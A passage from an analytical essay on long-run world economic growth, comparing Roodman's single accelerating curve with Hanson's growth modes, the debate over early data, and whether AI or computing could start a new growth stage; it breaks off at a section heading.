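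His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most of the actual record since 10,000 BCE lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Starting from 2019, half of the simulations reach infinity by 2047, and the chance that one never does is about 1 in 10^69. That last figure deserves suspicion because it is calculated on the assumption that the equation is correct, which leaves out the most likely way for the forecast to be wrong.

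Errors in the ancient data make little difference to the median date. It moved to 2050 when Roodman cut the oldest figures by almost two thirds, and later ones by less, and to 2043 when he raised them by a similar factor. The choice of what to measure matters far more. When the model is fitted to population alone, the median date is 2175. The model fails badly when fitted to income per person, which was nearly flat for millennia and then rose steeply, and the typical simulation explodes by 6600 BCE.

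Roodman also tested the model's predictions by fitting it only to data up to 1700 and simulating the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time using data up to the previous date, and actual output was above the 90th percentile both times. If the model were right, three results this high in a row would happen about one time in a thousand. From 1990 on, actual output was low relative to the simulations four times in a row. The curve fits the twelve thousand years well as a whole, but it underestimates the industrial take-off and overestimates growth in recent decades.

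### When output stopped turning into people

The recent errors have a fairly clear cause. Every version of the loop depends on extra output leading to extra people, which stopped happening in the twentieth century. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2019. Population growth in the United States began slowing earlier, falling from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

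Kremer's fuller model allows for such a break. Once technology improves too quickly for population growth to keep up, income per person starts to rise. If richer parents prefer smaller families, population growth eventually falls. Roodman, following the economist Oded Galor, explains that preference by education. Better technology makes schooling more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. On this account, the acceleration ended because technological progress itself lowered population growth.

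A reader who replied to Open Philanthropy's post of Roodman's essay thought nothing was left to explain. The reader argued that Kremer had already shown why growth sped up, that everyone knew why his simple model stopped working, and that models of early growth usually stop working. This seems right about population but less obviously right about output, which kept growing at a good pace after births slowed. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.6% a year, partly because China and other poor countries were catching up.

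Jones's idea that discoveries get harder helps to explain why growth has been so steady in the richest countries. If each advance makes the next one more difficult, a steady rate of increase in the number of researchers will produce steady economic growth. The world has about six times as many people as in 1875, yet American output per person has grown at about the same 1.7% a year since 1820. That is very hard to reconcile with B = 1, but it is what we would expect if a growing research effort has roughly kept pace with the increasing difficulty of discovery. The same reasoning implies that growth will slowly fade if the number of researchers levels off.

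### Would AI restore the loop?

AI might restore the link between economic output and the number of researchers. In a society where higher output no longer leads to a larger population, and so to more researchers, it could still pay for more computers. If AI systems could do research, their discoveries would raise output, which would pay for more AI researchers. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

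He does not take the infinity literally. New techniques take time to spread, and production uses up natural resources. When he added depletable resources to a related model, output took off, exhausted them and fell to zero. He concludes that an economy of this kind is unstable and might collapse as well as explode.

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, examined how far to trust the curve as a forecast. He first favoured it over the usual projections because those simply assume steady growth. He changed his mind after seeing that models like Jones's can explain both the ancient acceleration and modern steady growth. The main difference is that Roodman's model still assumes that output limits population, which has not been true in rich countries since about 1880.

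Davidson also noticed that the model overestimates present-day growth. It calculates growth from the size of the economy, without using recent growth rates, and its median prediction for 2020 was 7%. This explains why Roodman's median date for infinite output is only 28 years after his last observation. With a B of 0.55, an economy growing at 3% would take 61 years to reach infinity. Reaching it in 28 years would have required growth of about 6.5% in 2019.

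The correction delays the projected acceleration by decades. In Roodman's model, the median date for growth to reach 30% is 2043. When Davidson made the model start from 3.5%, the recent world average, the date moved to about 2075. A starting rate of 2%, which is closer to growth in the richest countries, moved it to 2110 or later. The 3.5% rate seems fairer because the model is about the world economy, but either rate could overcorrect if growth in recent decades has been unusually slow.

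He also objects that the predicted date of the explosion keeps moving later, and Roodman's own checks support this. With data only through 2000, the median date is 2031. Adding data through 2019 moves it to 2047.

The most serious problem for AI forecasting is that the curve assumes the loop is already working. If AI would restart the loop, the date of explosive growth depends on when capable AI arrives, and twelve thousand years of output figures contain no information about that. The new loop also wouldn't have to run at the old speed, since people can copy software in seconds, while a child takes two decades to raise. Nobody knows how quickly research by AI would run into diminishing returns. Davidson regards the model as a sign that growth could accelerate dramatically, but as a poor guide to when.

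### What is left of the revolutions

Roodman plots the whole record on a chart whose scales are both logarithmic, with time counting down to 2047. The data lie close to a straight line, and farming and industry appear as small deviations from it. Part of this smoothness comes from the scales, which give the ninety years from 1947 to 2037 as much width as the nine thousand before 1047, and the end date itself comes from the fit. His test on the nineteenth century is better evidence than the chart's appearance, and it counts against the idea that industry was only a small deviation. The economist Robin Hanson goes further and divides the same history into separate periods of steady growth.

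The case for fitting farming into the curve is stronger, if only because the early data are too sparse to show a sharp break. Computing fits the single-process view less well than farming or industry. If the curve still held, the computer age should be the fastest-growing period in history, and growth should still be speeding up. Ignoring the shocks and the small allowance for decay, a curve with a B of 0.55 that ends in 2047 gives growth of 2.1% in 1960, 3.2% in 1990 and 6.5% in 2019. Actual world growth was as high as 5% around 1960 and has mostly been lower since, so it fell below the curve as the internet and the smartphone spread.

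AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds the same pattern in De Long's figures, where growth rose with the size of the economy for most of history and then fell far behind the trend. The trend shows how fast the economy might have grown if extra output had kept producing extra people. Computers arrived just as extra output stopped doing so, so the shortfall doesn't measure what they contributed.

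## Growth as a series of separate modes

The main alternative to a single accelerating curve is a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy grew at a roughly constant rate until a much faster mode took over. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fitted such a model to two million years of world output. Roodman credits Hanson as the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long span. If Hanson is right, farming and industry were real breaks, and it makes sense to ask whether computing is another.

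### Fitting the modes

Hanson revised his paper several times, and in the May 2000 version he used 54 estimates of world output, mostly from De Long's preferred series. For the time before 10,000 BCE, De Long had relied on one author's forty-year-old speculations. Hanson replaced them with two figures from a newer study of genetic evidence, about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and about half a million in 750,000 BCE. His account of the whole hunting era therefore depends on very few numbers. Going from 10,000 people to 4 million takes 8.6 doublings, or about one every 230,000 years over two million years.

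His first model adds up several quantities that each grow at a constant rate. The fastest-growing one starts out tiny, has no visible effect for a long time and then overtakes the rest. Suppose a new kind of production makes up 1% of an economy and doubles every 15 years, while everything else doubles every 900 years. After about a century, the new part is half of the economy, and the whole economy soon grows almost as fast as the new part.

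Four such quantities fit the data well, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson gives the average error as 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. His model had an advantage, since it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three. He was unhappy with the 58-year mode, which didn't correspond to anything he could easily name. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum to match.

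He therefore tried a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution function. If x is the contribution of the old mode and y the contribution of the new one, total output is

Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the ordinary sum. As a becomes very large, Y approaches whichever of the two is larger, so growth switches abruptly from the old rate to the new one. When a is just above zero the switch is very slow. A little calculus shows that the economy's growth rate at any moment is a weighted average of the two modes' own rates:

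g = (1 − w)·g_x + w·g_y, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The weight w is one half when x and y are equal. With this formula Hanson needed only three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of world output | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | about 150 times | 8.9 | not estimated |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
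| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 145 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The doublings of world output measure how much larger each mode made the economy than earlier modes alone would have. Industry's 9.2 doublings mean that by 2000 the economy was about 600 times as large as it would have been without industry. Hanson measures the speed-up for hunting against the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, though he admits that brain size is not directly comparable with world output.

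The two values of a describe very different transitions. Farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, so one largely replaced the other. Hanson suggests that farming and industry helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques improved farming. In his formula, when the two contributions are equal, this mutual help makes the economy about 1,600 times as large as either would be alone.

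On the fitted numbers, w took about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90% when farming replaced hunting. The same rise for industry takes about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234. Hanson still calls the farming transition the sharp one because he measures each transition against the new mode's doubling time. The farming transition lasted fewer than three of farming's doubling times, while the industrial transition lasts nearly seventy of industry's.

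Hanson later described the first transition differently. In a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he wrote that his model predicts a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to about 5,000 years ago. He cited signs that complex tools and settled life both began early, including a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan. This is hard to reconcile with a value of 2.4, which puts most of the acceleration within a few thousand years. A slow build-up would also fit the single curve.

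### Computing within the industrial mode

Computing is not one of the modes in the table. Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) begins with a list of humanity's great steps that includes language, farming, industry and computers. It then excludes language and computers, along with fire, writing, cities, steam engines and electricity, because none of them changed the growth rate enough. Hanson thinks most big inventions help keep a mode growing at its usual pace.

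The fit is reasonable evidence that computing had not become a dominant new mode by 2000. It is much weaker evidence about whether a new mode had just begun, because a new mode hardly affects total output while it is small. Hanson suggests looking instead for activities that already grow at the pace of the next mode. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. By 2000, computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades.

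That makes computing a weak candidate for a new growth mode. Hanson also points out that many things grow faster than the economy for a while but almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them. A new mode would at first look much like an ordinary boom in one industry.

### A doubling time of two weeks

Hanson assumed that if there is another mode, its speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing that by the speed-ups for hunting, farming and industry gives possible doubling times for the next mode of about 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

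The new mode would also arrive quickly. If its takeover lasted as many of its own doublings as industry's did, w would rise from 10% to 90% in about three years. The 2004 essay illustrates this with an economy that grows by 6% in 2040, 8% in 2042, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046.

Hanson called his estimate of the doubling time remarkably precise, but much of the precision comes from his choice of data and formula. In a March 2000 mailing-list post, Hal Finney quoted an earlier table in which the hunting economy doubled every 130,000 years, only about ten times as fast as the mode before it. If growth sped up tenfold from a doubling time of 6.3 years, the next doubling time would be about seven months. The model with four added quantities gives anything from about three weeks to four years. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* had put the range at one month to four years in June 1998.

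Hanson's wording also changed. The May 2000 version concludes that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, with a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. The version Hanson dated December 2000, as quoted in Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, says only that the economy "could see" such a change, with a doubling time of roughly two weeks or less. Its abstract describes the evidence as weak and gives the next doubling time in days, while the May abstract gives it in weeks. Hanson had become less confident that a new mode would come, but allowed that it might be slightly faster.

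Finney raised another difficulty when he reposted the 2004 essay. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. Finney asked how a similar technology could then push the economy into a new mode within a few years. The 2004 essay suggests that the technology could be machines that can do almost everything people do, which would remove the limit that slow population growth puts on the economy. That explains why growth could eventually be so fast, but it is less help in explaining why the change would take only a few years.

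### The record since 2000

The model's strangest feature is that it puts the arrival of industry in 2020. Finney asked whether farming really still produced more than industry. In the paper, Hanson concedes that the labels cannot be quite literal and that much of the modern non-farming economy must belong to the "old" mode. Replying to Finney, Hanson defended the 6.3-year doubling time by pointing out that growth midway through a transition is only half what it will be at the end.

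This gives the model a test. Industry's own rate is 0.693 / 6.3, or 11% a year, and farming's is 0.08%. At the crossover in 2020, growth should therefore have been the average of the two, about 5.5% a year, and still rising. The pandemic makes 2020 itself a poor year to check, so a longer period is fairer:

| 2000–2019 | Yearly growth | Increase in world output |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's three modes | 5.2% | 2.7-fold |
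| Hanson's sum of four quantities | 4.5% | 2.4-fold |
| Recorded, according to Roodman | 3.6% | 2-fold |
| Recorded, plus De Long's allowance for new goods | 4.3% | 2.3-fold |

The last row matters because Hanson fitted his model to De Long's preferred series, which includes that allowance, while Roodman's figures leave it out. Even with it, growth fell well short of the three-mode forecast. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* uses World Bank figures, in which output most recently doubled between 1997 and 2021, growing about 2.9% a year. Hanson's three modes imply that output should have grown three and a half times over those years.

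The trend in the three-mode curve is also wrong. The curve has growth rising from 2.5% a year in 1900 to 5.5% in 2020, but Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes growth since about 1900 as roughly constant.

The simpler sum did better, as it had in an earlier test by Hanson. He fitted both models only to data up to 1900 and used them to forecast the next hundred years. The sum predicted a 35-fold rise in world output and the three-mode model a 22-fold rise, while the actual rise was 37-fold. Hanson still preferred the three-mode model, although its total squared error on the full record was only 8.5% smaller than the sum's.

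The same problem affects the extrapolation. If industry's true doubling time is about 20 years, which is closer to the recent record, then industry grows about 45 times as fast as farming did, and Hanson's method puts the next doubling time between four weeks and five months. That would still be astonishingly fast, but the range is much wider than one or two weeks.

### How good are the early data?

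Comparing separate growth modes with a single curve requires knowing how fast the world grew before 1700, and Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) argues that nobody really knows. Garfinkel was checking Kremer's claim that, from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all trace back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. The background paper for *What We Owe the Future* describes the method behind all six population data sets it compared as "educated guess-work".

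Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence. Researchers can estimate how a region's population changed by radiocarbon dating its remains and counting how many come from each period. The counts often show isolated surges of growth, which the researchers usually attribute to the start of intensive farming there. This looks more like a series of jumps than steady acceleration. Growth for the world as a whole could still have followed a smooth curve, however, because many regional jumps at different dates can add up to a gradual rise.

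The counts may also mislead. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated the review with Garfinkel, doubted that they could track population while people were changing how they lived and what they left behind. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that they were useless for telling the two pictures apart. Genetic evidence has a similar weakness because, as a commenter explained, geneticists usually estimate an "effective" population size, which can shrink while the actual population grows. Hanson's estimate of 10,000 people in 2 million BCE comes from genetic evidence, so his figure for hunting may have the same flaw.

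Garfinkel then fitted a growth equation to the standard population figures up to 1700. The estimated range for B, which measures how strongly the growth rate depends on population size, was about −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes 0, which would mean that growth did not accelerate.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. Growth accelerates whenever B is above 0, and Roodman's own estimate is only about half of Kremer's, so a range that runs up to 0.5 is compatible with substantial acceleration. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. He had started by testing B = 1 and had never fully rewritten the document around the more important question of whether B is above 0.

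Christiano used simple arithmetic to show how much the evidence for acceleration before industry depends on the estimate of the economy's size in the year 1. If the world economy grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, growth at the same rate from 10,000 BCE would have expanded it about 13,000-fold before the year 1. Kremer's population figures show an increase of about fortyfold, so growth must have sped up at some point before industry. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold expansion, which is too close to fortyfold to prove much. Christiano agreed that the data for these centuries were probably too noisy to show acceleration.

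### Jumps or noise

Because the early data are so uninformative, the argument turned to which account to favour by default. Christiano favoured continuous acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions, whereas a three-mode model has to specify a growth rate for each mode and a date for each jump. He also thought it was inconsistent of Garfinkel to reject historians' population figures as too unreliable to use but trust their impression that the great revolutions were sudden. After 1500, when the data are best, growth sped up over several centuries. Hanson's fit supports Christiano on this point, since it needed either an unexplained 58-year mode or a transition lasting more than four hundred years.

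Garfinkel leaned towards a change of regime because the sources of growth seemed different before and after. Farming societies grew mostly by clearing land, adopting new crops and accumulating draft animals. They got nearly all their energy from plants, and organised science contributed almost nothing to their growth. He also pointed out that most of the key inventions came from Britain, while China, with about thirty times as many people and similarly advanced technology, made very little technical progress in the same period. Kremer's model can allow for one country going first, but it doesn't explain why that country was Britain.

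Christiano thought that a long list of differences weakened the case for a jump. He reasoned that if seven factors affect growth and each varies separately, growth should change gradually. Garfinkel answered that these factors changed within the same few centuries, and that historians have explanations for why. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal powered them. Christiano replied that if growth had already sped up before this supposed tipping point, the earlier speed-up was what he most wanted to forecast.

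Christiano and Hanson were closer to agreement on farming. Christiano accepted that growth could change fairly abruptly when the food people grew became large relative to the food they found. Hanson's sum uses the same reasoning, with a fast-growing quantity overtaking a slow-growing one.

Roodman objected to the modes on statistical grounds. He argued that anyone can draw a curve through the data and call the differences "error", so no curve can be rejected unless the model also describes how the errors behave. Hanson chose the curves with the smallest squared errors and, unlike Roodman, did not model the random shocks. His forecast for the years since 2000 was clearly too high, but his model provides no way to calculate how surprising an error of that size should be.

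Taken literally, the sum of exponentials also implies that industry already existed two million years ago and has grown at its own steady rate ever since. If it doubled every 15 years, its original share of output would have been a decimal point followed by about forty thousand zeros. Hanson offers a more sensible interpretation, in which a new mode becomes possible only once the economy is large, dense or technically advanced enough. Roodman had seen no simple equations that would produce growth in such episodes, but he still found the idea plausible because his own model had underestimated the industrial take-off.

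Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion, questioned whether steady growth is a single process. In his account, each improvement raises output by a limited amount and then stops adding to growth, as tractors do once every farm that can use one has one. Many such gains in succession look like exponential growth, and for the last two or three centuries they have come close together. If Howes is right, a mode has no built-in growth rate, and growth can rise gradually or suddenly depending on how quickly new improvements arrive.

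Garfinkel eventually judged the two accounts about equally plausible. That seems fair for farming, where the evidence is so thin. For industry, the slow acceleration after 1500 counts against a sudden jump, but a shift from one growth mode to another that took centuries would have left much the same record.

### Another speed-up, at no particular date

The dispute matters less for the future because both pictures allow growth to accelerate again. In the single-curve picture, this could happen if something restored the link between output and new ideas. In the picture of separate modes, growth has already jumped at least twice, and Hanson's fit gives no reason to think industry is the last mode. Karnofsky thinks his case for taking explosive growth seriously would be somewhat weaker if growth came in modes, but would survive. Roodman adds that a series of modes could still lead to infinity,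 since if a new mode doubled the economy every week or two, the next could follow within days and double it in seconds.

Growth would presumably reach physical limits first. Hanson considers a much slower case, in which the economy doubles every two years and the next mode lasts for twenty doublings. That would take forty years and make the economy about a million times larger.

Industry could also be the last mode in the series. A commenter on Garfinkel's review suggested that there may be a limited number of transformative inventions, and that people found most of them in the past two hundred years. In that case, the Industrial Revolution was the steep part of an S-shaped curve, and growth will gradually fade. The view that growth comes in distinct modes is as consistent with this outcome as with another jump.

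Neither picture gives a precise date for a jump. Hanson estimated dates by assuming that industry would last for as many doublings as an earlier mode. When he counted the growth that each mode added to world output, his three-mode model gave 1976 and 1996, both already past when he wrote, or 2072 if he used the growth of animal brains. When he counted each mode's own doublings while it dominated, the dates became 2067, 2075 and 2120. The sum of four quantities gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano expects acceleration to resume eventually but has little idea whether it will start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

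More careful calculation would not help much with so few cases. Hanson treats the number of doublings in each mode as an independent draw from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a third draw has a two-in-three chance of falling outside the range of the first two. Industry has already exceeded that range, with more than 9.2 doublings against 8.9 for hunting and 7.6 for farming. Two earlier cases provide almost no basis for estimating how many more doublings industry could have, and at recent growth rates each one takes about twenty years.

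## Information as a third stage after food and energy

Growth figures give little support for calling computing a third transition, so defenders of the idea argue instead that farming, industry and computing each raised the main limit of their time. Foragers could eat only what the land around them produced, and farming raised that limit. Farmers could do only as much work as muscle, wind, water and firewood allowed, until coal raised that limit. Industrial societies then needed to record, copy and calculate more than clerks with pens could manage, and computing raised the limit on how much information they could handle.

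The argument works only if information was scarce. Suppose a factory has enough coal and workers to build a hundred engines a week, but its office can handle only sixty orders. A faster office would let the factory build forty more engines a week, while more coal would not increase output. This kind of shortage seems to have occurred well before the computer. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimates that manufacturers had built about 1,500 calculating machines by 1890 and about 910,000 by 1920. He attributes this growth partly to businesses needing faster and more accurate bookkeeping. Governments had the same trouble with their records, and the United States used Herman Hollerith's punched-card tabulator, which could only count, for the 1890 census.

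### From knowledge workers to networks

The idea grew out of attempts to measure knowledge's share of the economy. In 1962, the economist Fritz Machlup calculated that producing knowledge made up 29% of an adjusted measure of American national output. According to *The I's have it*, an essay on librarianship that traces the phrase "information society", the management writer Peter Drucker built on Machlup's work in 1969 and projected that the share would soon reach half.

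The sociologist Daniel Bell turned the statistics into a theory of society in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973). He argued that societies organised around machines and the making of goods would give way to societies organised around theoretical knowledge. He expected scientists, engineers and other professionals to gain much of the influence that factory owners had held. Alvin Toffler's popular book *The Third Wave* (1980) extended the claim to daily life. Toffler thought people had learned from the factory to keep standard hours, attend standard schools and watch the same broadcasts. He expected computers to undo this by letting manufacturers make goods in small batches and letting people work from home, in an "electronic cottage".

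Manuel Castells, another sociologist, objected to this account because every society has depended on knowledge. In *The Rise of the Network Society* (1996), he argued that the new element was a feedback loop in which people use information technology to produce knowledge that improves the technology. He also thought cheap communication allowed loose networks of firms and people to outcompete rigid hierarchies. He directly compared the change to industrialization, with information technology playing the part that new sources of energy had played before.

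Some later versions give more detail on the economic mechanism. Martin Bruncko, an entrepreneur and former Slovak junior minister, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Beyond the Fourth Industrial Revolution* that farming and industry made individual producers more efficient, while cheap information makes the market between them more efficient. A manufacturer can find the best supplier of a part in seconds, and a traveller can find every spare room in a town. This is plausible, but once buyers and sellers can find each other without effort, the market can gain no more from easier searching, so growth would rise for a time and then fall back.

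*An Economy Viewed as a Far-from-Equilibrium System* summarises a different point made by the physicist Robert Ayres, that manufacturers once added value mainly by changing what materials were made of, later by changing their shape, and more recently by adding software. A typewriter is useful because of how its metal parts are arranged, so a new function requires a new machine, whereas most of a personal computer's usefulness comes from programs that its owner can replace in minutes.

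Grinin and Grinin (2015) give the most definite timetable in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Historical Process*, which treats computing as the start of a third "production revolution". They date the agrarian revolution from about 12,000 to perhaps 3,000 years ago, the industrial one from the late fifteenth century to the early nineteenth, and the cybernetic one from 1950 to the 2060s or 2070s. They expect the last phase, in which systems largely regulate themselves, to begin with medicine in the 2030s or 2040s. They also say that a production revolution brings vigorous growth in output and population. World population growth has halved since the late 1960s, so the prediction about population has not held so far for the cybernetic revolution.

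Hilbert (2020), in *Digital technology and social change*, goes furthest back, dividing technological history by what people learned to transform: materials in the Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages, energy in the industrial revolutions, and now information. His evidence includes the claim that every two and a half to three years humanity becomes able to store more information than in all of civilisation before. Each doubling of any quantity adds as much as everything before it, so the claim is important because the doubling time is so short.

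### Counting the world's information

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated the capacity of 60 technologies, from books and vinyl records to hard disks and mobile phones, between 1986 and 2007. Drawing on more than 1,100 sources, they multiplied the number of devices of each type by what one device could hold, send or compute. They then converted storage and communication into "optimally compressed" bits, the number left after the best available software has removed repetition. This conversion accounts for improvements in compression, which let people fit more on a disk in 2007 than on an identical disk in 1986.

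The follow-up by Hilbert and López (2012), *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, gives slightly revised growth rates:

| 1986–2007 | Yearly growth | Increase over the period |
|---|---|---|
| World economy | 6% | 3-fold |
| One-way broadcasting | 7% | 4-fold |
| Storage | 25% | 120-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 180-fold |
| General-purpose computers | 61% | 22,000-fold |
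| Special-purpose chips | 86% | 450,000-fold |

The 6% for the world economy must include inflation, since real growth was nearer 3%, so the gap is wider than it looks. The switch to digital storage was also fast. Hilbert (2018), in *Information Quantity*, estimates that digital devices held under 1% of stored information in 1986, over half by 2002 and over 99.5% by 2014. He puts total storage in 2014 at 4.6 zettabytes, or 4.6 thousand billion billion bytes. That would mean storage grew about 47% a year after 2007, nearly twice the earlier rate. But he based the 2014 figure on a mix of other estimates, so some of the acceleration may come from the change of method.

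Capacity figures don't measure how much information reached people. For storage, Hilbert and López counted capacity as though every disk were full. Most of the growth in computing capacity came from special-purpose chips, which made up 97% of the total by 2007. The largest group was graphics processors, which drew images on screens. Engineers later found that the same kind of chip was good at training AI systems, so this capacity was more useful than its first use suggested. Broadcasting, mostly television, still carried well over nine tenths of the bits that people sent one another, and it grew barely faster than the economy because people have limited time to watch.

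Bits are also a poor measure of meaning. A television picture takes far more bits than a page of print. Hilbert and López calculate that someone typing messages nonstop would need nearly three months to match the average person's telecommunications traffic for one day in 2007, because so much of that traffic was sound and images.

### The price of a calculation

Computing has the longer record, and Nordhaus's study of it is the best statistical evidence of a break with the past. He collected the prices and speeds of 253 devices and measured their computing power relative to a person working by hand. One unit is the power of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty. He calculated each device's cost per unit of computing power by adding its running costs to the cost of the capital tied up in it, then dividing by its speed.

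Between 1850 and 2006 the cost of a given amount of calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, after allowing for inflation. Nearly all of that fall came from the 1940s onwards. Before then, computing performance for a given price improved by around 3% a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy. A statistical test puts the most likely break in the trend at 1944, though it can't distinguish that year from the years around it. From 1945 to 1980 the cost halved about every 22 months, and after 1980 about every 13 months. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost has kept falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

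To cover such a long period, Nordhaus had to join several measures end to end, from the speed of addition to tests of complex software. He points out that none of the modern tests weights its tasks by economic importance. One of them includes quantum chromodynamics, a branch of particle physics that few people use computers to study. He also thinks his series may understate progress, since most of what a computer now does was unavailable at any price in 1900.

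Even an enormous fall in price can be worth surprisingly little. Suppose a family always spends a share s of its income on something, whatever the price. If the price falls by a factor of k, the family's purchasing power rises by a factor of

k^s

A household that spends 3% of its income on computing becomes about 51% better off when the price of computing falls a millionfold. A poor farming family that spends 60% of its income on food gains 52% when the price of food merely halves. These shares are illustrative, and the calculation holds them fixed, so it understates the gain if people spend more of their income on computing as it gets cheaper, as many have. The small share spent on computing still explains how the price of calculation could fall by a factor of trillions without transforming incomes as cheaper food or fuel would.

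### Digital code and the history of life

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, argue that digital technology has begun a new "major transition". Biologists use this term for a change in how living things store and pass on information, such as the move from RNA to DNA, the appearance of multicellular life, or language.

They argue that digital code does the things that made genes powerful. People and programs copy it, with error rates that can be far lower than DNA's. The copies compete, and some messages spread to millions of screens while most barely spread at all. The code also acts on the world, as when software sets prices or schedules metro repairs, and people or programs can recombine any piece of it with any other. Digital evolution is less blind than natural evolution because most changes are deliberate. For example, most of the 750 million edits that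 people had made to Wikipedia were attempts to improve it.

Then there is the sheer amount. Gillings and colleagues calculate that digital storage in 2014 could hold the genome of every living person some 500 times over. All the DNA in all the cells on Earth comes to far more, about 1.3 × 10^37 bytes, but they expect digital storage to match it in about 110 years. The time needed is the logarithm of the ratio between the two amounts, divided by the logarithm of yearly growth:

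t = ln(1.3 × 10^37 / 5 × 10^21) / ln(1 + g)

The answer is 110 years if storage grows at 38% a year, the top of the range they give. It is about 135 years at 30%, the bottom of the range, and about 160 at 25%, the rate Hilbert and López found for 1986 to 2007. All three estimates assume at least a century of unbroken growth, which is a bold assumption.

The comparison with human genomes also depends on counting one genome per person. Most cells in a body contain a copy, and Hilbert and López estimate that the DNA in a single adult holds around 10^22 bytes, more than all the world's digital storage in 2014. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) roughly estimates that living things also transmit about a billion times as much information per second as technology does.

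This arithmetic doesn't address the main question, whether people and computers are merging into a larger unit. In the clearest biological cases, parts that once reproduced alone can afterwards reproduce only as part of the whole, as happened to the bacteria that became mitochondria. Computers depend on people in this way, but people can still have children without computers, although Gillings and colleagues note that one in three American marriages now begins online. To the objection that computers can't reproduce on their own, they answer that a computer without power or instructions is no worse off than a starved plant. But a plant in good soil makes its own seeds, while no computer yet runs the mines and chip factories needed to make another. Their paper is more convincing as a description of growing dependence than as proof that a transition in the biologist's sense has happened.

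### Homes, jobs, messages and governments

Social effects offer a fairer comparison, since farming and industry clearly had them. Farming settled people in villages beside their fields, and industry drew them into towns, which held half the population of England and Wales by 1851 and half the world's by about 2007. Toffler expected computers to reverse this movement. Peña-López's table comparing the ages of humanity, in *The digital revolution is not (only) the fourth industrial revolution*, likewise gives the information age no fixed place of living. Working from home became much more common during the pandemic and has stayed so in rich countries, but the share of people living in towns keeps rising.

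Work changed more. Marc Porat sorted American jobs into four groups for a government report in 1977, counting as information workers everyone who mainly produced, processed or passed on information, from teachers and managers to typists. His figures, as later writers reproduce them, are roughly these:

| Share of American workers | 1900 | 1950 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 35% | 12% | 3% |
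| Industry | 27% | 38% | 29% |
| Information | 13% | 31% | 46% |
| Other services | 25% | 19% | 22% |

By 1970 information work employed a larger share of Americans than industry had at any of these dates. That change is large enough for a transition, but its timing makes it hard to credit to the computer, since the microprocessor went on sale in 1971, after nearly all of the increase in the table. Typewriters, telephones, filing cabinets and mass schooling were enough to create an information workforce. The American pattern is also not universal, since about a quarter of the world's workers still farm.

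The case for computing as a third stage is strongest in communication. Industry arguably did more to speed it up, because the Atlantic telegraph cable of 1866 cut the time a message took to cross the ocean from about ten days to minutes. But telegrams were expensive and few people sent them. More than two thirds of the world's people now use the internet, and most of them can send words, pictures or voice recordings to another continent for almost nothing.

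Government has changed less than Bell or Toffler might have expected. Early farming states taxed grain and kept some of the first written records to account for it. Industrial states took on mass schooling, pensions and health care, and in rich countries their spending rose from about a tenth of national income in the late nineteenth century to over two fifths by 1980. Computers have since made it far easier to identify and watch individuals. India's Aadhaar system, for example, links more than a billion people to their fingerprints and eye scans. But parliaments, courts and tax offices still do much the same jobs as in 1950. Peña-López suggests that a digital elite is replacing the bourgeoisie as the bourgeoisie replaced the nobility, but he gives no figures and offers his table only as material for reflection.

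Büchner, Hergesell and Kallinikos (2022) warn in *Digital transformation(s)* against reducing digitalisation to one principle with uniform effects, and this uneven record supports their warning.

### Does the list choose its own answer?

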